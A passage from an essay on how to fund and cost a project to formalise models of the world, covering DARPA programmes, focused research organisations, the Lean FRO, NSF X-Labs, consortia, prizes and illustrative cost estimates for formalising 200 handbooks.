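DARPA has also tried three times to have machines assemble models of parts of the world. Big Mechanism, which it announced in 2014, was about cancer. Pharmafile's *How ‘deep reading’ of the scientific literature will benefit pharma* (2015) gives the programme's budget as $45 million over four and a half years. Paul Cohen, who directed the programme, chose cancer because papers in the field describe how one protein affects another. He expected computers to find causes and effects there more easily than in sociology or economics, according to *Researchers develop automated technologies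 to analyze causes and effects* (2014).

SRI International, one of the contractors, describes three tasks called reading, assembly and explanation. Suppose one paper says that the protein MEK activates ERK. A reading program records the two proteins and the relation between them. Another paper may use the name MAPK1 for one form of ERK, so the assembly program has to work out that both papers concern the same step in a chain. The finished chain might then explain why a drug that blocks MEK slows a tumour's growth. The chain doesn't show how fast each step happens, though, and DARPA's *Big Mechanism* warned from the start that deduction and qualitative simulation would probably not capture the dynamics.

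The original plan for Big Mechanism was to work on every task in every phase, according to Defense One's *DOD wants a 'Big Mechanism' for mining research data* (2014). The final report (2022) by MITRE, the organisation that designed and ran the tests, describes a first phase focused on reading. That focus was probably wise, because an assembly program can't do much with facts that the reading program got wrong.

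The best-known reading software, Reach, extracted mechanisms from biomedical papers in bulk. *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms* reports that adding these mechanisms to pathways compiled by people helped to identify previously unrecognised patterns of altered genes in seven types of cancer. Researchers also went on using INDRA, assembly software from Harvard Medical School, after the programme ended. DARPA had hoped for causal models of unprecedented completeness, but the programme left no single, maintained model of cancer.

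World Modelers moved on to the subjects Cohen had considered harder. DARPA's *World Modelers* describes the aim as linking dozens of models through thousands of pathways and producing projections in weeks or even hours. The main test was food shortages in East Africa. American Institutes for Research's *DARPA World Modelers* reports that analysis there could take months or years and that data were sparse. According to Charles River Analytics' *SAUCE and Security*, DARPA paid $13 million for a four-year project on linking models and over $4.4 million for another on how sensitive the models' results were to uncertainty.

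A project on household and national food supplies ran from December 2018 to February 2022, and Columbia Climate School's *A Symbiotic Agent-Based Network Platform Linking Expert Knowledge and Machine Learning* now lists it as inactive. Part of the programme is still in use. CSIRO's *Linking agriculture household and transport modelling for national Food Security* describes an open-source platform, first built for the Horn of Africa, that links models of farms, households and roads. A planner can close a road in the model and see where food gets stuck. This is fairly close to the insulin problem, but the platform estimates what would happen and does not prove that nobody goes hungry.

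The third programme, ASKEM, concentrated on keeping models up to date. It followed a pilot in which the software company Galois helped officials adapt national epidemic models to local conditions, so that planners could see which model best estimated the need for intensive-care beds and ventilators (DARPA, 2021). Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Chooses Research Teams to Develop Models and Simulators for Data Management* describes nine teams working in two phases of 21 months, mainly on epidemics and space weather. The programme's total budget does not seem to be public, but one contract alone, due to finish in January 2026, was worth $19.3 million, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA picks Canadian firm for AI-based modelling research project*.

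Some of ASKEM's researchers stored epidemic models as Petri nets, the diagrams that HASH uses for supply chains. In these models, an infection is an event that takes one healthy person and one infected person and returns two infected people. Software can compare two teams' models event by event, or split the population by age group without anyone rewriting the equations. DARPA (2022) also wanted each model to carry a record of its sources and assumptions. A safety proof needs that record too, and ASKEM's code is public, so a formalisation project could reuse some of the code.

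The published sums for the three programmes total about $82 million, and the full amount must be higher. DARPA evidently considers machine-built models of the world worth funding, but each programme's most durable results were tools. Contracts ran out after a few years, and no hospital or food agency had agreed in advance to take over the models. HACMS was better prepared, because each experimental vehicle had a counterpart that a company or the military already cared about.

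### Non-profit start-ups with an end date

*Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, published in *Nature* in 2022 by Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and four colleagues, argued that FROs should take on medium-sized projects that universities, investors and government laboratories neglect. It suggested that each FRO have total funding of $20 million to $100 million over about five years and goals fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in a measurement or a set amount of data. The founders run an FRO much like a company, with its own full-time engineers and scientists, whose jobs don't depend on publishing.

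Marblestone and Gamick set up a non-profit, Convergent Research, in 2021 to launch focused research organisations (FROs). Four years later, their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* reported that an FRO usually has 10 to 30 staff and a budget of $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. Recruitment went better than they had feared, even though FROs offer neither permanent posts nor shares that could make someone rich.

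Convergent Research had less success with milestones. It copied DARPA's practice of writing precise targets into contracts, but found that nobody could forecast the right targets years ahead. Its FROs now have a fixed long-term aim, set points for deciding whether to continue, and short-term tasks that the team revises several times a year. This is sensible for research, but it makes it easier for a team to keep changing what counts as success. Convergent Research sits on the FROs' boards partly to prevent that. It also asks every team to plan from the start for its results to go to a permanent foundation, a government or a company.

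Thirty people working for seven years would do 210 person-years of work, so even a large focused research organisation could not have built Cyc by hand. It could write shared definitions, build tools and test a few models thoroughly.

### The Lean FRO after three years

The Lean FRO, part of Convergent Research, is the closest example. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining, with money from the Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the philanthropist Richard Merkin. Lean was already about ten years old and Mathlib depended on it, so the new organisation had users from the start. It hired specialists to improve Lean's speed, documentation and standard library, work that earns academics little credit.

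Its plan for September 2026 to February 2027 covers only six months because, Lean FRO explains, the field is changing too quickly for yearly plans. For some of its new tools, success means active users and documents that people have published with them, a better measure than lines of code. Three items in the plan would also help anyone formalising deliveries:

- A new command will let users recheck a proof with several independently written checkers, in case one has a fault.
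- In a project called Hex, people write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the code and the proofs.
- Palomar, a public registry, records the exact statement of each verified result, the libraries it relies on and reviewers' comments.

Lean FRO's first term ends in July 2028. In its second year, it said it wanted to become a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust, which collect membership fees from companies that use the software. Its latest plan gives no date for the change. Large gifts and commercial interest in AI-written proofs make it look likely to survive, but relying on donations would not fulfil its promise to become self-sufficient. Its success so far is also weak evidence that a library of cool boxes would succeed, because nobody yet depends on such a library.

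### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has since taken a similar approach with public money. AIP traces its Tech Labs initiative partly to Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, who proposed funding 25 independent laboratories at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years, or at least $1.75 billion in total. In May 2026 NSF renamed the initiative X-Labs and announced up to $1.5 billion for it over ten years, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Plans $1.5B Funding for 'Breakthrough' X-Labs Science Partnerships*.

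NSF offers a team up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months of planning. The best teams can then get up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and possibly further funding afterwards. If every team took the maximum for three years, $1.5 billion would pay for ten. A team must control its own money, hiring and patents, and make research decisions in days, even if a university hosts it at first. NSF pays for a milestone only once the team has completed it. During planning, each team also submits small, medium and large budgets so that NSF can see what extra money would buy.

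Of the five topics NSF chose for 2026, AI for physical systems is the closest to a formal world model. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call* gives a deadline of 7 January 2027 and says that NSF will reject simulation-only work with no plan for moving to the real world. A team that proved limits on a delivery robot's behaviour and then tested the robot might qualify, but a free library of facts about cool boxes probably would not, because NSF wants technologies that private investors will take over and excludes projects whose main product is a test facility.

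The planning phase of NSF's X-Labs initiative was due to begin in December 2026, according to R&D World. In early December NSF's page on X-Labs named no winners, so the initiative has not yet produced evidence on whether its teams do better than grant holders.

### Consortia and local ownership

A consortium has no natural end date, so it is the obvious choice for work that needs upkeep. Its members make decisions together, keep their own staff, and judge progress by whether the shared product helps them.

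The OBO Foundry coordinates biological ontologies, including the Gene Ontology. Barry Smith and colleagues set out the idea in 2007, when biologists were writing ontologies that overlapped and could not be combined. The Foundry asks each group to publish under an open licence, use a common format, stay within a stated subject and show that several independent users rely on its work. Each ontology has its own maintainers and one named contact who is responsible for it. When editors retire a term, they do not reuse its identifier, so old records keep their meaning.

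Most of these rules would suit a library of delivery models. The people who test cool boxes could be responsible for defining "cold enough", and pharmacists for defining "usable dose". Each proof could cite the exact version of every definition it used. But the Foundry relies mainly on volunteers and its members' own grants, and some of the ontologies in its registry have lost their maintainers. Losing maintainers would be more serious for delivery models than for lists of terms, because an outdated limit on delivery delays could lead a depot to trust a schedule that is no longer safe.

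Shared decisions are slow because a proposal can easily fail even when each member is likely to accept it. If 12 members must all approve a definition, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting it, all 12 will accept only 28% of the time. Agreement on a definition of "delivered dose" would be even less likely, because the supplier would want its responsibility to end at the depot and the hospital would want it to end at the patient's door. The Foundry avoids many such votes by letting each group decide within its own subject, but groups still argue about where one subject ends and the next begins.

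Free-riding can ruin a consortium even if everyone values its product. Suppose upkeep costs £300,000 a year and 60 depots pay £5,000 each. A depot that leaves saves its £5,000 and can still download the files. If ten leave, the other 50 must pay £6,000 each, so any depot that values membership at less than £6,000 leaves too, and the fee rises again. A consortium can slow this by giving members something that outsiders don't get, such as a vote on what to model next or help with repairing a broken proof. A health authority could stop it by making membership a condition of its delivery contracts.

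MCC, the industrial consortium where Cyc began, reduced free-riding in a different way. From 1982 it let member companies choose which research programmes to pay for, and at first only those that had paid for a programme could use its results. This also limited who could benefit. The companies did not send as many of their best people as MCC wanted, so it recruited most of its researchers itself, and members were then slow to turn the results into products. Its board voted to close it in 2000. MCC had to persuade rivals to want the same research, whereas biologists stay in the OBO Foundry partly because they already use one another's terms.

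### Prizes and promises to buy

A sponsor can also create a customer by offering a prize, without employing any researchers. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless car finished a desert course fastest, and no car got further than about seven miles. The following year it offered $2 million and five vehicles finished. The goal was very clear, but entrants for a prize have to find their own money, and the winner has no duty to maintain anything afterwards.

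In an advance purchase commitment, buyers promise to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets their specification. Several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. A health service could promise a yearly fee for any cool-box model that passes its tests, for as long as the supplier keeps the model valid, so that the fee also covers upkeep. Both methods work best when somebody can write the test in advance, which isn't possible for most models of patients and drivers.

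### How each design copes with the four obstacles

| Design | Finish line | Users | Credit | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA programme | Good, if the director can devise a real test | Can pay for trials but cannot compel adoption | Contract money helps, though academics still need papers | Poor |
| FRO | Good for a single tool or library | Has to find them itself | Salaries largely solve it | Only if somebody takes over |
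| Consortium | Poor, because members want different things | Good, because members are the users | Employers decide what to reward | Good while members keep paying |
| Prize | Good | Poor | Publicity and money for the winner | None |
| Purchase commitment | Good | Good | Revenue replaces it | Good, if payment depends on upkeep |

Few suppliers would spend years on an unproven method, and few health services would promise money for it. A purchase commitment therefore needs another arrangement to come first, even though it looks like the best option in theory. An agency programme can take that early risk, but its funding ends just as maintenance begins.

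### A sequence with places to stop

A formalisation project could use these designs in turn, much as seL4 went from a research group through HACMS to a foundation. Unlike seL4, it should arrange each handover in advance.

**An agency programme** would try the method in one domain for about three years. Refrigerated medicines are a good candidate because equipment buyers already rely on a crude version of what the programme would produce. The World Health Organization has laboratories test vaccine cool boxes and publishes a list of how many hours each one stays cold when it is 43°C outside. UNICEF buys boxes from that list. A formal model would use this figure to calculate a limit on how long a box stays cold at other temperatures, or when a driver keeps opening it.

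The programme also needs an anchor customer, an organisation that commits in advance to use the result and preferably to pay for it. UNICEF might be the customer for the boxes, and a regional health service for the delivery schedules. The customer would agree to plan some of its rounds with the models if they passed the tests. A separate team, like the attackers in HACMS, would try to break the models by leaving boxes in the sun and feeding in false thermometer readings.

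The agency should not begin until a customer has signed. It should stop after 18 months if new boxes of the same design get warm faster than the model allows. By the end of the three years, the models should also have passed an acceptance test on withheld winter records. If the boxes pass and the schedules fail, the project should continue with equipment alone. Regardless of what has been proved, the customer hasn't gained much if dispatchers still redo every plan by hand.

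**An FRO** would then spend about five years turning those models into a library that people outside the organisation can use. Most of its staff would write definitions, run measurements and check drafts written by AI systems. Its central claim would be that the library makes the next model less work to build. To test this, two similar teams would each model deliveries in a new city halfway through the project, one with the library and one without it. If the library doesn't save at least, say, a third of the work, the FRO should publish what it has and close early, because customers would be better off with separate small models.

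AI progress could make the library less valuable. If an AI system can write a good model of any depot in an afternoon, the team without the library may finish just as quickly. The measurements would still be worth sharing, so the FRO could drop the library and keep the test laboratory.

**A consortium** of health services, distributors and equipment makers would take over the upkeep. It should start meeting two years before the FRO ends, so that members have time to agree on rules and learn how the library works before the FRO's staff leave. If members have not committed enough money for the first few years of upkeep when the FRO has one year left, the FRO should stop adding models and spend that year documenting the existing ones for whoever wants them.

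Each premise about the world would have an owner and an expiry date. If the owner of a premise, such as a limit on delivery delays, did not renew it, the library would no longer certify new schedules that rely on it. The consortium could then fail without endangering patients, since depots would go back to planning by hand when they could not get a schedule certified. The consortium should also drop any model that no longer has users, even if its definitions are elegant and took years to write.

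## What a serious effort would cost

Nobody seems to have published a costed plan for formalising the world. Before paying even for a pilot, a funder would want to know roughly what the full project might cost if the pilot succeeded. The closest estimate is in a short note by Wiedijk on the cost of a library of mathematics. It multiplies a handful of numbers, so anyone who disagrees with one can replace it. Totals that extend his method to other subjects are illustrative and help show which assumptions matter most, but the true cost could easily be ten times higher or lower.

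### Twelve textbooks

Wiedijk estimated how much work it would take to build a library good enough for mathematicians to formalise new results routinely. He multiplied several rough factors, as astronomers do in Drake's equation to guess the number of civilisations in the galaxy.

He assumed that the library should contain what working mathematicians take for granted, which is approximately an undergraduate degree. Six Dutch universities taught almost the same 12 subjects, and he allowed a 400-page textbook for each:

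12 subjects × 400 pages × 3 kilobytes per page × 4 × 2.5 person-years per megabyte ≈ 140 person-years

The 4 is the De Bruijn factor, which was close to 4 in the formalisations he had measured. The 2.5 is a compromise between the rates of two projects. A team at Nijmegen had needed about three person-years to write a megabyte of formal text, and contributors to the Mizar library had needed about two. By this estimate, formalising one textbook would take about 12 person-years, which is as much formalising as is done in six doctorates.

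Wiedijk thought the estimate could be too high or too low. Better proof assistants might reduce the De Bruijn factor, perhaps even below 1, but textbooks skip results that take years to formalise. He hoped the total would discourage individuals and small groups from thinking they could do the job alone.

### Two hundred handbooks

To apply the formula to an empirical subject, suppose each domain has a 1,000-page handbook, like the one our hydraulics engineer spent three years on. At 3 kilobytes a page and a De Bruijn factor of 4, its formal version is about 11.7 megabytes long and takes 29 person-years to write. If a person-year costs $200,000 including overheads, the illustrative totals are:

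| Domains | Person-years | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | $6 million |
| 10 | 290 | $59 million |
| 200 | 5,900 | $1.2 billion |

Two hundred handbooks might cover much of engineering, medicine, transport and law, although nobody has listed them. Writing them would take about six times as much labour as the lower estimate for Cyc.

The De Bruijn factor is the weakest number in this estimate, because it comes from mathematics. A handbook might need less formal text per page than a mathematics book, since a table of pipe sizes needs no proof. It might also need far more, because handbooks leave out conditions that every engineer knows. Recent AI-written formalisations have had factors of roughly 6.5 for a combinatorics textbook and 125 for sphere packing. Formalising the 200 handbooks would cost $1.9 billion at a factor of 6.5 and $37 billion at 125. The $37 billion figure is probably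 much too high, because later handbooks could reuse the groundwork of earlier ones.

### What other projects paid

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost of adding one statement to various knowledge bases. He divided Cyc's $120 million cost by its 21 million assertions and got $5.71 each. His estimate for Freebase, a public knowledge base that Google has closed, was $2.25 per statement. For programs that extract statements automatically, it was 1 to 15 cents.

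Paulheim also estimated that one Cyc assertion took 9.5 minutes, which can't be right if the other figures are. At that rate, 21 million assertions would take 3.3 million hours. Over 1,000 person-years, that is about 3,300 hours a year, or 64 hours every week. With a normal working year of 1,700 hours, an assertion would have taken a little under five minutes. The mistake doesn't affect the estimate of $5.71 per assertion, which depends only on the total cost and the number of assertions.

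Automatic extraction is cheap, but its errors matter when someone has to rely on the results. The YAGO paper estimated that about 95% of the system's facts, which come mainly from Wikipedia, were correct. The 2010 paper on NELL, a program that read web pages, reported 74%. At YAGO's rate, the 50 premises behind an insulin schedule would include two or three false ones on average, and at NELL's about 13. A person could check each extracted statement, but if each check took five minutes, checking would cost as much as having Cyc's staff write the statements.

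Project Halo's costs are closer to those of formalising a handbook because its teams started from a textbook. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*, a web page by software developers whom the project later helped to fund, puts the cost at $10,000 per textbook page. For 70 pages that is $700,000, though the web page doesn't make clear whether each of the three teams spent that much. In 2003, $10,000 was worth over $17,000 in today's money, about three times what Wiedijk's formula implies.

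According to Semantic MediaWiki, Halo's systems failed mainly because the engineers who wrote the formal text didn't understand enough chemistry. The second phase, which began in January 2004, therefore developed tools to let scientists write and test the knowledge themselves. A budget for 200 handbooks would similarly have to pay for refrigeration engineers and pharmacists, as well as people who know Lean.

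The effort spent on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, provides a check from software. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, gives a total of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof. That total includes new research, tools and libraries, which probably explains why DARPA's programme directors gave only 13 person-years. The group thought it could repeat the job in fewer than 10.

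The seL4 proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. At 3 kilobytes a page, that is just over 10 megabytes, for which Wiedijk's rate predicts 26 person-years, very close to the actual total. His De Bruijn factor is much too low for seL4, whose proof is about 27 times as long as the 7,500 lines of code it covers. With a factor of 27, the 200 handbooks would cost $7.9 billion. A line of program code contains more than a line of a handbook, so 27 is probably too high for most pages, but a demanding proof can reach it.

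The group's later figure of less than $400 per line of code excludes one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. It comes from a blog post by a member of the group, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). A similar kernel without a proof had still cost a third to a half as much.

All these unit costs can be converted to a price per page. The Cyc row of the table assumes that a handbook page needs 50 assertions, and the seL4 row assumes 57 lines per page, as in the printed proof.

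| Basis (illustrative) | Cost per page | Cost of 200 handbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | $290 | $57 million |
| Wiedijk's formula | $5,900 | $1.2 billion |
| Project Halo, without inflation | $10,000 | $2 billion |
| seL4 | Under $23,000 | Under $4.6 billion |

The highest price is 80 times the lowest, mainly because the four projects produced different things. Cyc's staff wrote rules that were usually true, without proving anything, while the seL4 group proved that a program does exactly what its specification allows. A model for safety proofs needs a standard closer to the seL4 group's, so the estimate of $1.2 billion for doing the work by hand is more likely to be too low than too high.

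### AI writes, people check

AI has already made writing much cheaper than any of these figures except perhaps Cyc's. Gloeckle and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 a page for the combinatorics textbook. At that rate, 200 handbooks would cost $40 million, which is 29 times less than the formula gives. If better-organised agents bring the savings the team expects, the cost would be roughly 90 to 290 times less than the formula gives. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the machine's part of the writing will be 100 times cheaper.

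People still have to check the result. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* reports that experts spent about six person-months on one logic textbook, although AI agents wrote most of the formal text. The experts dealt with more than 600 problems and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, unstated assumptions and central theorems. At $200,000 a year, their time would cost $100,000, or nearly $300 for each of the 341 items formalised. Gloeckle and colleagues paid about the same per item for computing.

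So a careful team should probably budget twice the machine's price, or $400 a page. Two hundred handbooks would then cost $80 million, about a fifteenth of the cost of formalising them by hand. Even this may be too low, because someone formalising a handbook also has to decide what to do when the book seems to be wrong, and *From Lecture Notes to Lean* still leaves that decision to human judgement.

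A cheaper option is to let another AI system do the checking. Garg had AI agents formalise the papers in his economics library without writing any Lean himself. The first 13 papers and about five more in progress used roughly $16,400 of computing, or around $1,000 each. AI judges compared the formal statements with the originals, while people had checked only a few. Garg calls human checking "the key bottleneck", and admits that he couldn't easily tell whether the Lean version of one of his own definitions was right. He accepts that AI judges may not be enough when the stakes are high.

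### The cost of finding out whether it is true

None of these prices includes validation, and no comparable project provides a reliable figure for its cost, so the budget must list that cost as unknown.

Suppose it costs three times as much as writing by hand, or $17.6 million per handbook. If each page contains five claims that need checking, a 1,000-page handbook contains 5,000, which leaves about $3,500 for each. That pays for 30 hours of work, which is plenty for heating a cool box and writing up the result but far too little for recording a year of deliveries at eight depots.

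The multiple will vary between subjects. Engineers have measured the friction of water in pipes for well over a century, so validating a hydraulics handbook may mostly mean finding the old measurements and checking the range they cover. A handbook on how patients store and use medicines would need new observations for almost every page.

The table gives illustrative totals for 200 domains. The validation cost is always a multiple of the $1.2 billion cost of writing by hand, because writing faster with AI doesn't make the measurements cheaper.

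| Validation costs | People write everything | AI makes writing 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.2 billion | $12 million |
| As much as writing by hand | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 3 times as much | $4.7 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 10 times as much | $12.9 billion | $11.7 billion |

If validation costs three times as much as writing, cutting the cost of writing by 99% reduces the total by only a quarter. Automated laboratories and cheap sensors would help more. If they halved the cost of validation, the project with AI writers would cost about $1.8 billion.

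### Upkeep and computing

Even mathematicians have to revise what they have formalised. Wiedijk estimated that writing an article for the Mizar library took a month and that later revisions added another half month. Trustworthy Systems reports that the seL4 proof files grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015, partly because new kernel features needed proofs.

Some premises in a model of the world will also stop being true. If a tenth of the $4.7 billion project needed redoing each year, upkeep would cost $470 million a year, and total upkeep would match the original cost after ten years. A tenth is probably too high for pipes and too low for contracts, most of which might need replacing every two or three years. AI can repair a proof after someone changes a definition, but somebody still has to notice when the world changes, such as when a supplier revises its terms.

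Computing looks like a smaller expense, but the available figures depend on discounts and subsidies. At Gloeckle and colleagues' price, the computing for 200 handbooks comes to the same $40 million. Their bill was about $100,000, but it would have been $430,000 if the AI provider had charged full price each time an agent reread the same text. Garg received his $200-a-month subscription free, and says that an academic budget could not have covered the work without OpenAI's subsidy. A project of 200 handbooks couldn't count on similar subsidies.

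Costs are also hard to predict from month to month. Building the library in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* cost $20,206 in computing. Spending rose in steps, because agents periodically had to finish a long chain of proofs or repair many results that a change had broken.

The cost of using the models is harder to estimate. Checking the proof of a weekly insulin schedule costs almost nothing. Searching for a safe plan across a whole health service could be expensive, and training an AI system inside a detailed simulation of the world could cost more than the rest of the budget.

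### Would it cost less than the Large Hadron Collider?

Dalrymple wanted to do that kind of training. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* seems to be the only source for his belief that the plan would still cost less than the collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. He proofread the post, so it presumably reports his view correctly, but it contains no calculation.

In *Cost comparisons*, CERN puts the price of its collider at 4.6 billion Swiss francs, or about $4 billion, which it compares to the cost of three skyscrapers or two seasons of Formula 1 racing. The figure excludes running costs, and CERN saved money by using a tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine.

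The illustrative project of 200 handbooks would cost $4.7 billion if people did the writing and $3.5 billion if AI made writing 100 times cheaper. The collider cost about $4 billion. With AI doing the writing, the project would stay below that price as long as validation cost less than about 3.4 times as much as writing by hand. Ten years of upkeep would push the total well above the collider's price, but the collider has also needed money to run.

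Dalrymple's plan was much broader than 200 handbooks. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* describes reviewing two million scientific papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. Formalising all of them at about $1,000 each would cost $2 billion, not including the cost of checking the results. If only one in 100 mattered, formalising those would cost $20 million. A person would still have to approve the selection, and at an hour per paper, that would take nearly 1,200 person-years and cost about $235 million.

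Formalising computers could cost much more than formalising papers. One reviewer of the plan understood it to require formal verification of everything on the computers involved. The Linux kernel alone, which most servers run, has about 40 million lines of code. At seL4's $400 a line, verifying it would cost $16 billion, four times the price of the collider. But any one server uses only a small part of Linux, and AI may already have made such proofs much cheaper. A project could also avoid most of the work by using a cautious model that rules out any action that might exploit an unknown software flaw, though the AI system becomes less useful as more actions are ruled out.

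Dalrymple's comparison is reasonable for a large library of models of equipment and well-studied processes, especially if AI writes most of it. For a model that covers everything a powerful AI system might affect, the comparison is little more than speculation, because the price depends on validation and computing costs that nobody has estimated.

### Paying in three stages

A funder could gather evidence before committing the full $3.5 billion by starting with an agency programme, then moving to a focused research organisation and finally a consortium, as described earlier. Each stage would replace some of the guesses in this estimate with real prices.

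In the illustrative budget, people write most of the pilot by hand for $6 million, and validation costs another $18 million. Computing and a team of attackers bring the total to roughly $25 million. After the pilot, AI writes the drafts and experts check them at $400 a page, so each further domain costs about $18 million, nearly all of it for validation.

| Stage | Illustrative cost | Result that would justify the next payment |
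|---|---|---|
| Pilot: refrigerated medicines, about three years | $25 million | The customer plans real deliveries with the models, and validation costs no more than three times as much as writing by hand |
| Nine more domains, about five years | $160 million | The ten domains save their users at least $37 million a year, and later domains need fewer new measurements than earlier ones |
| A broad library: up to 190 more domains, ten at a time | $180 million for each ten, $3.4 billion in all | Each group of ten has enough paying users to cover its upkeep before work on the next begins |

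The pilot's most valuable result might be its estimate of the validation multiple. If the multiple turned out to be 10, a library of 200 domains would cost about $12 billion, and the funder would do better to formalise only cool boxes and other equipment. The pilot team should record what each premise cost to test and whether it concerned a machine, a contract or a person, because a single average would hide how much more it cost to test premises about drivers than premises about cool boxes.

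The second payment is too large for a typical focused research organisation. Marblestone and Gamick put the top of the range at $50 million, about a third of the payment, so the funder would have to fund several such organisations or cover fewer domains. The required saving of $37 million a year is the cost of the first two stages, about $185 million, spread over ten years, plus a tenth of that cost each year for upkeep. Only savings beyond what users would have got from their own small models should count towards it.

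At this stage, reuse saves much money only if it reduces the measurements needed for each new domain. With AI writing the drafts, a library that cuts writing work by a third saves only about $130,000 per domain. If a third of the measurements also carry over, each new domain costs about $12 million instead of $18 million, and the last 190 domains cost $2.3 billion instead of $3.4 billion. The planned comparison of teams with and without the library should therefore include spending on tests and records as well as writing time.

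If the funder pays for the broad library in groups of ten models, it can lose at most $180 million on any one group. It can also start with equipment and leave patients and drivers until last, paying for those models only if the pilot found useful limits on people's behaviour at a price somebody was prepared to pay.
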